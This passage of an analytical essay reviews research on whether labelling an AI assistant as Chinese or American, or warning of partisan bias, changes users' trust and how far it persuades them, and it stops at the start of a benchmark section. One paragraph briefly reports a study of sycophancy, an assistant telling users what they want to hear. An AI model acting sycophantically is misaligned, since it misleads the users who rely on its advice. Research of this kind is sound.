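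Huang and colleagues argue that adjusting for age, gender and student status strengthens their case for an effect of origin. But each respondent rated both assistants, so differences between respondents cannot have produced the average gap between the two. The doubt is whether differences between the assistants other than origin produced it, and adjusting for respondents' characteristics does not address that.

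The order of the questions may also have contributed. In the printed questionnaire, people rated the Party and the government before rating either assistant, and DeepSeek before ChatGPT. Questions about whether officials are trustworthy could put someone in a patriotic or resentful mood just before they judge a Chinese product. The questionnaire also never told respondents which country either assistant came from or asked them where they thought it came from. Most surely knew, but the researchers could not relate perceived origin to the ratings.

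### Safe from whom?

Interviews can show some of the reasons behind ratings like these. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang describe 20 interviews with regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Of the 20, 17 strongly preferred Chinese tools such as DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance) and ERNIE Bot (Baidu) to ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers found participants through community contacts and an open call, so the reasons people gave are more useful than the proportion, which is weak evidence of preferences in Shanghai, let alone China.

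Some of them wanted their data to stay in China. An office worker said that if a domestic company misused her data, she could seek protection as a Chinese citizen, but if the data leaked abroad, "I wouldn't even know which number to call". A product manager used DeepSeek for daily work because he thought it was safer for company data, and sometimes used ChatGPT when he wanted something more creative. A high-school teacher preferred Doubao for preparing lessons because it felt "like supporting our own team".

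Others trusted foreign assistants more on certain subjects. A lawyer said that when he asked a Chinese assistant about the government's shortcomings, it gave template answers that named no real flaws, while ChatGPT gave several specific criticisms, so he concluded that ChatGPT was more trustworthy. Qu and Wang point out that an answer that feels more real to such a user may only match the candour he prefers, without being closer to the truth. The lawyer's comparison is still better evidence than a country's reputation. Whether Chinese models withhold information is a separate question that researchers can test directly.

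A single rating of trust would misrepresent one graduate student, who chose between DeepSeek and ChatGPT according to which government might read her words. She normally used DeepSeek because she suspected that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT, "because at least then the Chinese government won't know what I said". Her own government might care about her complaints, while the American government has little reason to.

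Qu and Wang divide these reasons into two kinds of trust. Procedural trust is confidence in the rules and legal protections around a system, and the Shanghai users tended to place it in Chinese assistants. Epistemic trust is confidence that the answers are candid and complete, and several of the users placed it in foreign assistants. The student's choice does not fit neatly into either kind, because she picked ChatGPT for her complaints out of fear of being watched, not for the quality of its answers.

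### One rating, several reasons

People who report low trust in an assistant in these surveys may doubt its accuracy, worry about where their data goes, feel they ought to support their own country's products, or fear that a government will read what they write. The scales often combine several of these reasons. In the Wuhan questionnaire, for example, a statement about sharing one's work progress, emotional state and ideas counts towards affective trust. A user who finds ChatGPT cold would disagree with it, but so would one who feels warmly towards ChatGPT and fears a data leak.

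The reasons matter because they justify different behaviour. A user who doubts an assistant's accuracy on a subject has good reason to check its answers on that subject. Fear of surveillance is a reason to be careful about what one types, but not to disbelieve the replies. The teacher's loyalty to Doubao is a reason to choose it over an equally good rival, but not to accept its answers unchecked. If privacy worries lead people to reject correct answers, or patriotism leads them to accept wrong ones, their trust matches the assistant's accuracy less well, even though the worry or the patriotism was reasonable.

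A ranking of countries by trust therefore can't show whether people rely on the right answers or how much origin contributes to their trust. People may also come to trust an assistant by using it. Someone who has worked with DeepSeek every day for months will probably come to trust it wherever it was made, and people who distrust it may never have started using it. The polls are at least about countries, whereas the Chinese studies compare two sets of products that differ in much besides origin.

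## Does changing only the country label change how people treat an assistant?

In the debate experiment by Liu and colleagues, everyone talked to the same assistant, labelled either American or Chinese. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side by about the same amount under both labels. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a difference the experiment could have detected.

### What the participants did

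The researchers recruited participants in April 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. Graduates were still overrepresented (53 per cent, against 37 per cent of the population). Each participant was randomly assigned one of two statements, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid", and rated their agreement with it as 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. With no midpoint on the scale, everyone had to take a side.

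Next they read a short description of a new AI model. The two versions differed only in the model's name and nationality. Both called it "state-of-the-art" and said it showed "the forefront of technological achievement" in its country's AI research. Before interacting with the assistant, participants filled in the questionnaire that separates functionality trust from human-like trust.

For the debate, the researchers gave GPT-4o each person's starting opinion and instructed it to argue for the opposite one. Participants had to write at least ten words per turn, could not paste text, and had to finish three rounds before continuing. Afterwards they marked their agreement again, rated how objective the assistant had been, and answered two questions that checked whether they remembered its name and country.

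The assistant argued against every participant, so the researchers converted all the opinions to one scale, from 0 (complete disagreement with the assistant's side) to 100 (complete agreement). Everyone therefore started at 40 or below.

### How far opinions moved

The average opinion rose from 25.4 before the debate to 35.8 after it. Answers came in steps of 20, so this is about the rise we would see if half the participants moved one step towards the assistant and the rest didn't move. On average, participants still disagreed with the assistant at the end.

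Some of that rise may not be due to persuasion. Some people will give a slightly different answer the second time even if nothing has persuaded them, and those who start at the end of the scale can only move towards the middle. Others may feel they ought to change their answer after a debate. The experiment had no group that answered twice without debating the statement, so it cannot separate these influences from the effect of the arguments. They should affect both labels equally, so the comparison between labels still holds, but the assistant's persuasive effect may be smaller than ten points.

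The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about an American assistant would give the higher rating about 57 per cent of the time. Functionality trust was almost identical in the two groups, but participants had just read that the model was state of the art, so the country label could do little to change their view of its competence. Studies of ordinary goods found larger effects when the country was the only information people had.

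People gave all these trust ratings before the debate. Afterwards, they rated only the assistant's objectivity, not its honesty or benevolence, and the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably. It is therefore unclear whether talking to the "Chinese" assistant closed the gap in human-like trust.

### What it takes to show that a label does nothing

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if two groups were the same. Unsurprising data don't show that the groups are the same, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Liu and colleagues therefore added two other methods.

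An equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen limit. Researchers assume that the true difference is at least as large as the limit, first in one direction and then in the other, and check whether the data would be surprising in each case. If the data would be surprising both times, they conclude that the true difference lies inside the limit. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 0.28 standard deviations because that was the smallest difference their study had a good chance of detecting. The limit therefore depends on the sample size, and a smaller effect could still matter in practice.

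A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 12 in favour of "no difference" means that the data are 12 times as likely if the label has no effect as they are under the alternative hypothesis. The approximation that the researchers used assumes a vague alternative under which very large effects are plausible, so a small observed difference is strong evidence against it. The same difference would be much weaker evidence against the hypothesis that the label has a small effect. With 403 people, the approximation cannot give a factor above about 20, which is the result when the two groups match exactly.

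The table gives the main comparisons. The researchers do not report standardised gaps for opinion change and objectivity, but these can be calculated from their test statistics.

| What the researchers compared | Gap between labels (standard deviations) | Inside the ±0.28 limit? | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like trust, before the debate | 0.26, lower for "Chinese" | No, a reliable difference | – |
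| Functionality trust, before the debate | 0.00 | Yes | 20.1 |
| Change in opinion | about 0.10 | Yes (p = .037) | 12.0 |
| Perceived objectivity, after the debate | about 0.12 | Narrowly not shown (p = .063) | 9.0 |
| Concessions in the debate | 0.04, fewer to "Chinese" | Yes | 18.4 |
| Counter-arguments in the debate | 0.23, fewer against "Chinese" | Not shown | 1.5 |
| Anger in the debate | 0.19, more towards "Chinese" | Not shown | 3.1 |

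The label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, which the researchers report as a real effect. An equally large drop in persuasion would have fallen just inside the range that counts as no effect in the equivalence test for opinion change.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The limit of 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points, since the average shift of 10.4 points equals 0.59 standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 17.6 points. Five points is roughly half of the average shift, or one person in four moving one step less on the six-step scale.

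The experiment is therefore good evidence that the Chinese label did not cut the assistant's persuasive effect by half or more. It may not rule out a cut of a quarter or a third, because the observed gap between the groups was about 1.8 points and Liu and colleagues do not state which group moved further.

If people with the "Chinese" assistant moved 1.8 points less, a true reduction of 3.6 points, about a third of the average shift, would fit the data exactly as well as no reduction, because the observed gap is halfway between the two. If they moved 1.8 points more, a 3.6-point reduction would be dozens of times less likely than none, and even a reduction of more than about one point would be hard to reconcile with the data. The conclusion that the label has no effect is much stronger in the second case.

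Most of the observed gap probably comes from the surveillance topic. With about 200 people per topic, the Bayes factor of 14.1 for social media is close to the maximum and implies almost no gap. The Bayes factor of 3.5 for surveillance corresponds to a gap of about four points, again in an unstated direction. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten, so it doesn't prove that the label had an effect. But the researchers had expected the label to matter more for surveillance, the political topic, and the sample for that topic was too small to pass the equivalence test.

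Settling such questions would take a much larger experiment. Researchers would need about 2,400 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point drop.

### What people wrote

The researchers also had a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, rate all 1,209 messages from participants for agreement with the statement, without showing it which label each writer had seen. The model also counted concessions and counter-arguments and noted any insults to the assistant or its country. As a check, two other programs converted the sentences into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how close each sentence was to agreement or disagreement.

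Under both labels, people moved towards the assistant's side from round to round, and concessions roughly tripled after the first round. By GPT-5.5's ratings, people debating social media moved about 11.5 points per round and those debating surveillance about 7. The two checking programs also found this difference. Because the method was sensitive enough to detect a difference between topics, finding no label effect is more informative.

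Participants were rarely hostile. Only 4 of the 543 messages to the "American" assistant and 6 of the 666 to the "Chinese" one disparaged the assistant or its origin. An automatic test for abusive language at first found much more of it in the social media debates, mostly because participants were repeating the statement they were debating. When the researchers replaced topic words such as "stupid" with neutral ones, about nine tenths of the excess disappeared.

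However, Liu and colleagues give two figures for the movement in these messages that are hard to reconcile. They report that movement from the first round to the last differed between labels by 0.00 standard deviations. Their model of change per round implies that people with the "Chinese" assistant moved about 2.7 points further, or 0.10 standard deviations. With three evenly spaced rounds, the two calculations should agree. Neither figure is reliably different from zero, and neither is evidence that people resisted the Chinese label. If the larger figure is right, the groups match within 0.28 standard deviations, but not within the claimed 0.20.

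The messages are also an imperfect record of opinion. GPT-5.5's ratings of how much people's opinions changed correlated only modestly with self-reported change, and the two checking programs' measures did not correlate reliably with self-reported change. Someone may concede a point to be polite or to finish a paid task, then mark the same answer as before.

### The people who forgot the label

Before the analysis, the researchers removed the 40 of 443 participants who failed to recall the assistant's name or country. This seems like a cautious choice for a study that finds no effect. People who have forgotten a label are unlikely to react to it, so leaving them out makes any effect of the label easier to detect.

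However, this rule can undermine random assignment, which makes two groups alike only if the researchers keep everyone they assigned. The researchers excluded these participants after they had seen the label and held the debate. If one label was easier to remember than the other, the exclusions removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

The final groups are uneven. At three messages per person, the 543 messages with the "American" assistant come from 181 people and the 666 with the "Chinese" one from 222. If each person had been assigned by coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Alternatively, the 443 original participants may have been split evenly into 221 and 222. Removing all 40 excluded people from the American group would then leave exactly 181 and 222. People may remember a name like ZhengheAI and a Chinese company better than DiscoveryAI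 and an American one, though it would be surprising if nobody forgot the Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues do not report how many exclusions came from each group.

The exclusions would not overturn the main result even in the extreme case. If all 40 excluded people had been in the American group and none had changed their minds, that group's average shift would fall from about 10.4 points to 8.5. The exclusions could therefore have created or hidden a gap of about two points, which is as large as the one observed, but they could hardly have hidden a gap of five.

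### Why distrust might not have weakened the arguments

Liu and colleagues suggest that people treat an assistant mainly as a tool. On this view, the participants doubted whether the "Chinese" assistant meant well, but still thought it competent and judged its arguments on their merits.

A small drop in trust and a weak link between trust and opinion would explain the result equally well, without people having deliberately separated the tool from its origin. The label lowered human-like trust by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and trust may have only a weak influence on persuasion. If a drop of one standard deviation in trust lowered people's final opinion by a fifth of a standard deviation, the label would lower that opinion by about one point, which an experiment of this size would almost certainly not detect.

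In a further analysis, Liu and colleagues found that among people who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" assistant, those who thought it more competent moved further towards its side, while those who thought it more honest and benevolent moved less. They propose that seeing a foreign assistant as a sincere character with its own intentions leads people to ask whose interests it serves. They present this as an idea for later research, which seems right. The two kinds of trust are closely correlated, and a statistical model can easily give closely correlated predictors opposite signs by accident. The pattern also appeared in only one of four groups.

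The researchers also measured collective narcissism, an inflated belief in the greatness of one's own group together with a readiness to take offence on its behalf. People who scored high changed their views less under both labels, although the researchers had expected them to resist the "Chinese" assistant in particular. This finding was small and unplanned, but it suggests that the trait made people harder to persuade in general.

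Several features of the experiment limit how far the result extends, most of them noted by Liu and colleagues themselves:

- Neither statement touched a conflict between the two countries. An assistant that argues about Taiwan or trade may have a visible interest in the outcome, and the label could then matter more.
- The assistant stayed polite throughout. Pressure or an obvious falsehood might make people remember where they think it comes from.
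- Three rounds may be too few for suspicion or fatigue to build up.
- Participants could not walk away. Someone who would never install a Chinese app still had to complete the debate, so the experiment bypasses the decision to use an assistant in the first place. The research on animosity towards a rival country's goods suggests that this is where a label does most of its work.

The kind of label may matter too. The researchers contrast their result with an experiment in which Americans were harder to persuade after reading that a chatbot was biased against their own party. They suggest that, for most Americans, China is a more distant opponent than the other party.

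Chinese participants might show the reverse pattern or react in some other way. Huang and colleagues cite parallel surveys in which people in China and the United States each trusted their own government most, and their geopolitical rival least, to govern AI worldwide. But those surveys measured trust in governments, and a person can distrust the American government's AI policy and still find ChatGPT's arguments sound.

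### When the subject is the user's own country

The effect may also be missing because neither debate statement named a country. Across four studies in *The Domestic AI Advantage*, Shen, Hu and Liang (2026) found that consumers were more likely to adopt content written by a domestic AI system than by a foreign one when it was about their own country. They had no preference when the content was about a foreign country.

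This pattern helps separate explanations that a general preference for domestic assistants would not. Suppose a Brazilian wants one text about Carnival and another about Japanese tea ceremonies. Loyalty to Brazil or dislike of American companies would affect her choice of assistant for both. If she prefers the Brazilian assistant only for Carnival, that points to a belief about competence. Shen and colleagues support this explanation, that people assume, without any special knowledge of AI, that a domestic system handles domestic matters better.

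The advantage also shrank when the foreign system's maker tried to adapt it to the local market. This fits the same explanation, because people have less reason to doubt a foreign assistant's local knowledge once its maker has worked to improve it. But people may also see the effort as a sign of respect and reward it without concluding that the assistant knows more.

These studies can be reconciled with the debate experiment, in which the label left beliefs about competence unchanged. Liu and colleagues asked about competence in general, before participants knew what the assistant would argue. A person can think two assistants equally capable overall and still expect the American one to know more about Medicare. Roth and Romeo described a similar mechanism for ordinary goods, in which a country's reputation matters when its perceived strengths match the product.

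The debate experiment may therefore have used the kind of subject where origin matters least. A better test would have people debate something specific to one country, such as American gun laws or Chinese factory wages. Shen and colleagues' result predicts that the "American" assistant would then be more persuasive to Americans on gun laws but have no advantage on factory wages. The equal shift that Liu and colleagues found on surveillance and social media neither supports nor weakens this prediction.

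Deciding whether to use a text is also different from deciding whether to believe an answer. A shopkeeper who picks the domestic assistant's text for a holiday advertisement wants it to sound right to local customers, while someone who asks whether a tenant can legally withhold rent needs a correct answer. The belief that domestic assistants know domestic matters better may be a good guide for one decision and a poor one for the other.

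Not everyone trusts domestic assistants more on domestic subjects. A Shanghai lawyer quoted in Melbourne Asia Review trusted ChatGPT more than Chinese assistants on his own government's failings, presumably because he expected a more candid answer rather than because he thought it had better information about China. When a government restricts what its country's assistants may say about a subject, users' expectations about candour can outweigh their expectations about local knowledge, and the domestic advantage may reverse.

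### A third label

Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* describes an experiment that keeps an AI system's performance the same but attributes the system to the home country, a rival power, or an international open-source community (volunteers and organisations in many countries who develop software in public). The third label can show whether people favour their own country's assistant or penalise the rival's.

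The open-source label serves as a neutral baseline. If people rate the home system above the open-source one, but rate the open-source and rival systems the same, they are favouring their own country. If they rate the home and open-source systems the same, but rate the rival lower, they are penalising the rival.

Cheng's seminar abstract reports that people judge AI by the geopolitical identity it represents as well as by its capabilities. It does not rank the three labels or give the size of the effect, so it is not yet clear whether people favour or penalise an assistant because of its country label. Open source is also an imperfect neutral point, since people may rate it higher because they associate it with transparency or lower because they associate it with amateurs.

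His two other studies examined influences on attitudes that a label experiment alone would miss. One analysed social media discussion of three cases: a domestic hardware company under foreign sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. Stories of the country as a victim of foreign technology policy had spread from discussion of the sanctioned company to discussion of the foreign AI system, while people discussed the domestic system in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. The other study, a survey experiment in the same country, found that reading about a technological threat to the nation significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards the foreign system.

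This suggests that the effect of a label can change with the news. The word "American" or "Chinese" reminds people of current stories about that country, and a sanctions dispute can make those stories more hostile within weeks. Liu and colleagues gave their participants a flattering description of a Chinese company and didn't mention any conflict, so their result probably applies to calm periods. The same experiment might find a larger effect just after a spying scandal.

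Cheng's survey experiment does not contradict the American experiment by Liu and colleagues. Cheng measured feelings towards the foreign system, which are close to human-like trust, and human-like trust fell in the American experiment too. The two results would conflict only if a change in feelings must also change what people do with an assistant's arguments, and Liu and colleagues did not find such an effect.

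### Putting money on it

*Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024) uses a trust game, a method from economics that, unlike a questionnaire, puts money at stake. In a standard trust game, one player receives some money and decides how much to send to another. The amount grows before it reaches the second player, who then decides how much to send back. Sending a lot earns the first player money if the partner is fair and loses money if the partner is greedy, so the amount sent measures trust.

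Two studies, one in a laboratory in China and one online in the United States, had 160 participants each. Both varied whether the AI partner belonged to the participant's own group and whether it seemed human-like. In both countries, people placed more trust in AI partners from their own group and in human-like ones. In the American study, an emotional connection with the partner explained part of the effect.

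Huang and colleagues cite this work as evidence of an inherent advantage for domestic AI, but that goes beyond what it shows. Sun and colleagues describe the partners as ingroup and outgroup, and a group in such experiments can be anything from a nation to a team invented for the study. Their results show that group membership can affect how people in both countries treat an AI partner, but not how much of that effect a national label would produce.

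The game also differs from the debate in that a player who sends money depends entirely on the partner's goodwill, with no argument to weigh and nothing to check. In the debate, participants could judge the assistant's reasons for themselves, whatever they thought of its motives. A label that mainly changes beliefs about motives should therefore matter more in the game. It should likewise matter more when a user asks an assistant for a fact they cannot check than for an argument they can follow.

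## Why did a partisan warning weaken an AI's persuasion when a national label did not?

In the debate experiment by Liu and colleagues, an assistant changed Americans' opinions by about the same amount whether it was labeled American or Chinese. A few months earlier, two political scientists at Leiden University had found that a short warning about ChatGPT's political bias cut its persuasive effect by more than a quarter. In both experiments, Americans recruited through Prolific talked for three rounds with an OpenAI model that argued against one of their beliefs. The main difference was what they read about the assistant beforehand.

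### How party cues change opinions

A party cue is information about which political party supports a policy. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Cohen gave liberal and conservative students an invented newspaper report on a welfare reform. The reform paid a family almost $800 a month plus medical insurance, housing help and college tuition in one version, and $250 a month with little else in the other. Half the students read that nearly all House Democrats backed the reform, and half read that nearly all House Republicans did.

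Liberals rated the reform 5.5 out of 7 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.2 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.5 with Republican backing and 2.7 with Democratic backing. The reform's generosity had no direct effect on either group's ratings. Conservatives gave even the generous version 6.1 when they believed it was a Republican plan.

The students did care about the policy's content when they didn't know the parties' positions. In a second study, liberals without that information preferred the generous version (4.75 against 3.31). Liberals who were told that Democrats backed the stringent version and Republicans the generous one preferred the stringent version. Students in all the studies said the details of the policy had shaped their opinions far more than their party's position had. Cohen studied small groups of students chosen for their strong political views, so the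 results show how powerful a party cue can be, but not how powerful it usually is.

Party cues had weaker effects in other experiments. Bullock (2011) pointed out that people in experiments on party cues often learn very little about the policy. For example, Berinsky (2009) gave Americans one to three sentences about the reasons for a military intervention in South Korea and the likely casualties. Switching both parties from opposition to support raised people's own support by 12 to 22 per cent, while changing the reasons and casualties moved it by 5 to 12 per cent. Bullock's own two experiments gave people more information about the policy, and the policy's content affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cue did.

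The political climate also matters. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) varied the strength of the arguments on an issue and how far apart the parties were on it. People tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties were close, but when the parties were polarised, they followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and were more confident in the resulting opinion.

### Shortcut or defence?

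One explanation of party cues is that they work as a shortcut, so someone with no time to study a welfare bill trusts the judgment of the party they usually agree with. The other is motivated reasoning, in which the cue reminds people which side they are on and they look for reasons to defend that side.

If people use the cue as a shortcut, they should put less effort into the message once they see the cue, and good information should weaken the cue's influence. If the cue makes them defend their side, they should put in at least as much effort as they would without it, but use it to come up with counter-arguments. The effect should then be strongest among people who identify closely with their party or dislike the other one.

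In Cohen's study of conservative students, those who knew the parties' positions reported reading the article as carefully as those who didn't, and remembered about as many details (9.8 against 10.1). In another study, liberal students read about a job-training programme. Those who learned that Democrats opposed it were more likely to think of drawbacks, such as that it offered only menial work, while the others thought more about its benefits. This shift in the balance of positive and negative thoughts accounted for almost half of the party cue's effect on attitudes.

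This looks like a defensive reaction, but it also fits a sensible shortcut. A liberal who learns that Democrats oppose a job programme has some reason to suspect that the jobs are bad.

Studies in which information weakened party cues favour the shortcut explanation. A London School of Economics summary (LSE, 2019) describes a study in which Democrats backed either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on their party's position. They stopped doing this when the researchers explained that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a newer study by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear information about a policy also weakened party cues, but encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect on them. If people followed their party only to save effort, the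 encouragement should have weakened the cues too. They may have been willing to think but lacked the facts they needed.

### Warning people about ChatGPT

In these experiments, the cue was about the policy. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, applied it to the speaker instead. In December 2025 and January 2026 they asked Americans about six claims that run against the consensus among academic economists:

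- The government should balance its budget in hard times, as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad for the country.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American products makes the country wealthier.

Among the 2,414 people who answered, 93 per cent agreed at least moderately with one or more of the claims. The analysis covered 2,144 people, who each talked for three rounds with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) about a claim they believed. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

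Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The control group saw a waiting screen. The undirected-warning group read that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that companies try to reduce bias. The light-warning group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party and that its answers might therefore be subtly biased against their own side. Republicans read about left-leaning material from newspapers and universities, and Democrats about right-leaning material from cable news and the social network X.

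The strong warning added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of Altman with a leading politician from the other party.

People rated their belief in the claim from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Average belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The light warning reduced persuasion by 23 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 35) and the strong warning by 28 per cent (16 to 40). The share of people who gave up the claim completely was 34.4 per cent in the control group and 22.1 per cent in the strong-warning group.

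The undirected warning made almost no difference, and it is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about a sixth. The facts about Altman in the strong warning added little, if anything, to the effect of the light warning, since the gap between the two was small enough to be due to chance. The analysis included the roughly one-fifth of participants who later misremembered which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned, so the effect on people who took the warning in may be larger.

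People who saw the strong warning also rated ChatGPT less persuasive (by 0.31 standard deviations), were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions (0.20), and trusted AI chatbots in general a little less (0.10). Unlike Cohen's students, who denied that their party had influenced them, these people noticed that the arguments had persuaded them less.

The assistant was arguing for the economists' view, so these warnings made users' beliefs less accurate, at least if the economists are right. The researchers also warned people about opposite biases in the same model, and the warnings had no reliably different effect on Democrats and Republicans. ChatGPT can hardly lean towards both parties overall, so at least one group became more sceptical for a poor reason.

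### What the warned users did

DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to test the two explanations of party cues. People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, and were not noticeably more dismissive. If they had been taking a shortcut, they should have written less or dismissed the arguments.

To measure this, the researchers had another OpenAI model compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative. Each conversation was in about 30 comparisons. A statistical method similar to those that rank chess players by their results then placed everyone on a single scale.

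The researchers think motivated reasoning best explains this pattern. But motivated reasoning should also have produced a larger effect among strong partisans and people who dislike the other party, and they found no significant difference for either group. The effect also persisted for claims that go against the person's own party, such as a Republican's belief in rent control. Differences between subgroups are hard to detect even with 2,144 people, so these results weaken the case for motivated reasoning without ruling it out.

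The warned users may also have argued because they were sensibly checking a source they had reason to doubt, rather than being defensive. A house buyer who learns that the estate agent works for the seller will likewise ask more questions. Since the assistant's arguments were sound by economists' standards, thorough checking should have persuaded many of the warned users. But they had only three rounds, and they had mostly their own knowledge to check the arguments against, which had led them to the mistaken belief.

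### A stated bias and a bare label

People who read the partisan warning knew that ChatGPT's answers might lean against their own side, and on which kinds of subject. Those who read about "ZhengheAI" knew only that it was state of the art and made by a Chinese company, so to discount its arguments they would have had to guess which way a Chinese assistant leans on surveillance, or on whether social media makes people stupid. Cohen similarly points out that a political party's views tell people little about which kitchenware to choose.

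The warning that mentioned bias without giving its direction had almost no effect, which is the best evidence for this explanation. It isn't a clean test, because the warning also reassured people that companies were working on the problem.

Warning people about an assistant's fault does not always reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Warnings that described this fault lowered people's moral trust in the assistant by up to 0.18 standard deviations and lowered their ratings of its objectivity, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The Chinese label similarly lowered human-like trust but not persuasion.

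Sycophancy, however, favours the user, while the partisan warnings described a bias against the user. Perhaps people resist an assistant's arguments only when they think it is biased against them and know roughly how. The word "Chinese" may suggest to some Americans that an assistant is biased against them, but it does not indicate how.

### A real product and an invented one

The partisan warnings were about ChatGPT, which many participants had presumably used. Trump had already called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats had criticised it for reproducing racial and gender bias. A warning that ChatGPT is biased could therefore confirm something people had already heard, whereas nobody had heard anything about ZhengheAI.

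In research on ordinary products, a country label usually matters most when people know nothing else about the product. By that logic, the label on an invented assistant should have had an unusually large effect. Neither experiment included both a real and an invented assistant, so neither shows how much it mattered whether the assistant was real or invented.

### The other party and a rival country

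Liu and colleagues suggest that most Americans see China as a more distant opponent than the other party. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments offer little direct support for it. If hostility weakened the assistant's arguments, the most hostile people should have resisted most. But dislike of the other party made no significant difference in the partisan experiment, and in the national one, people with an inflated and easily offended pride in their country did not respond differently to the Chinese label.

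Comparing people within one country might miss the effect, though. If nearly all Americans react more strongly to the other party than to China, even the mildest partisans would react enough to hide the pattern.

The subjects also differed. American parties disagree over taxes, immigration and rent control, so a partisan bias is clearly relevant to an assistant's arguments about them. The United States and China do not disagree over either subject in the national experiment. The partisan warning may therefore have had a stronger effect because it was relevant to the subject, rather than because of hostility to the other party.

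### Too few people to see it

A 28 per cent cut in persuasion in the national experiment would have been about 2.9 points on its 100-point scale, or 0.17 standard deviations, which is well inside the range that Liu and colleagues counted as no effect (±0.28). With 403 people, they had just under a 40 per cent chance of detecting a cut of that size. DiGiuseppe and Robison had aimed for 500 people in each group because they calculated that they would need that many to detect a 25 per cent cut reliably.

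The two results may not conflict. Liu and colleagues do not state which group moved further, so a cut of 28 per cent may fit their data well or poorly.

What people wrote is better evidence of a real difference. The strong partisan warning made people argue more, but people with the "Chinese" assistant made slightly fewer counter-arguments than those with the "American" one. That gap may well be chance, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Still, if the national label were a weaker version of the partisan warning, people with the "Chinese" assistant should have made more counter-arguments.

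The two experiments are therefore compatible with all four explanations, but the evidence for them is uneven. The small sample could explain the missing effect on opinions, but not why people argued less rather than more. The stated bias has the most direct support, which comes from comparing the directed and undirected warnings. The evidence on hostility is weak and mostly against that explanation, and the effect of using a real product is untested.

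### An experiment that would separate them

The obvious next step is to vary the source of the suspected bias and the way people learn about it in one experiment. Everyone would talk to the same assistant, under the same invented name, about a false claim they believe. A control group would read nothing about its background, and four other groups would read one of these descriptions:

- **National, bare label:** a Chinese company made the assistant.
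- **National, stated bias:** a Chinese company made it, and its training data lean towards the Chinese government's views, so its answers may be biased against American positions.
- **Partisan, bare label:** the founder of the company that made it supports the other party.
- **Partisan, stated bias:** the founder supports the other party, and the training data lean towards that party's views, so its answers may be biased against the reader's side.

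The bare partisan label is the most useful addition, because DiGiuseppe and Robison only ever presented the facts about Altman together with a warning about biased data. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | National, bare | National, stated bias | Partisan, bare | Partisan, stated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People need to know the direction of the bias | No cut | Cut | No cut | Cut |
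| Hostility to the other party is enough | No cut | No cut | Cut | Cut |
| Both are necessary | No cut | No cut | No cut | Cut |
| Any rival source has an effect, but the earlier sample was too small | Cut | Cut | Cut | Cut |

Repeating the two partisan conditions with ChatGPT itself would test whether a real product makes the warning more effective.

Trade deficits would be a good subject for testing both warnings, because an assistant that argues they are harmless is defending Chinese exports and also taking a side in American politics. Rent control would make a good comparison, since China has no stake in it. If the national warning reduced persuasion on trade but not on rent control, people would be responding to a conflict of interest rather than to China in general.

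Researchers should also record whether the assistant argues for what its supposed makers would want. Cohen found that students rated a policy higher when it went against its backers' usual leanings, whichever party the students favoured. A "Chinese" assistant that argued against Chinese interests might likewise seem more credible because of its label.

Testing whether stating a bias matters more for one source than for the other requires the largest sample. Suppose it cuts persuasion by 28 per cent when the source is the other party and not at all when it is China, and the assistant is otherwise as persuasive as ChatGPT was in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group. Researchers would then need about 2,300 people across the four conditions, or 570 in each, plus a control group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the warning about China worked half as well as the partisan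 one, they would need about 9,200 across the four conditions.

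## Does a model's country of origin predict how accurate its answers are?

In the debate experiment, nobody could have gained by trusting the "Chinese" assistant less, because both groups were talking to the same OpenAI model. But when people choose between real Chinese and American assistants, a model's origin could help predict how often it is right, and how much it helps depends on what they ask.

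### Mathematics, code and general knowledge

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese AI models. In April 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in six of the nine tests (CAISI, 2026). A dash marks a test that did not run properly.

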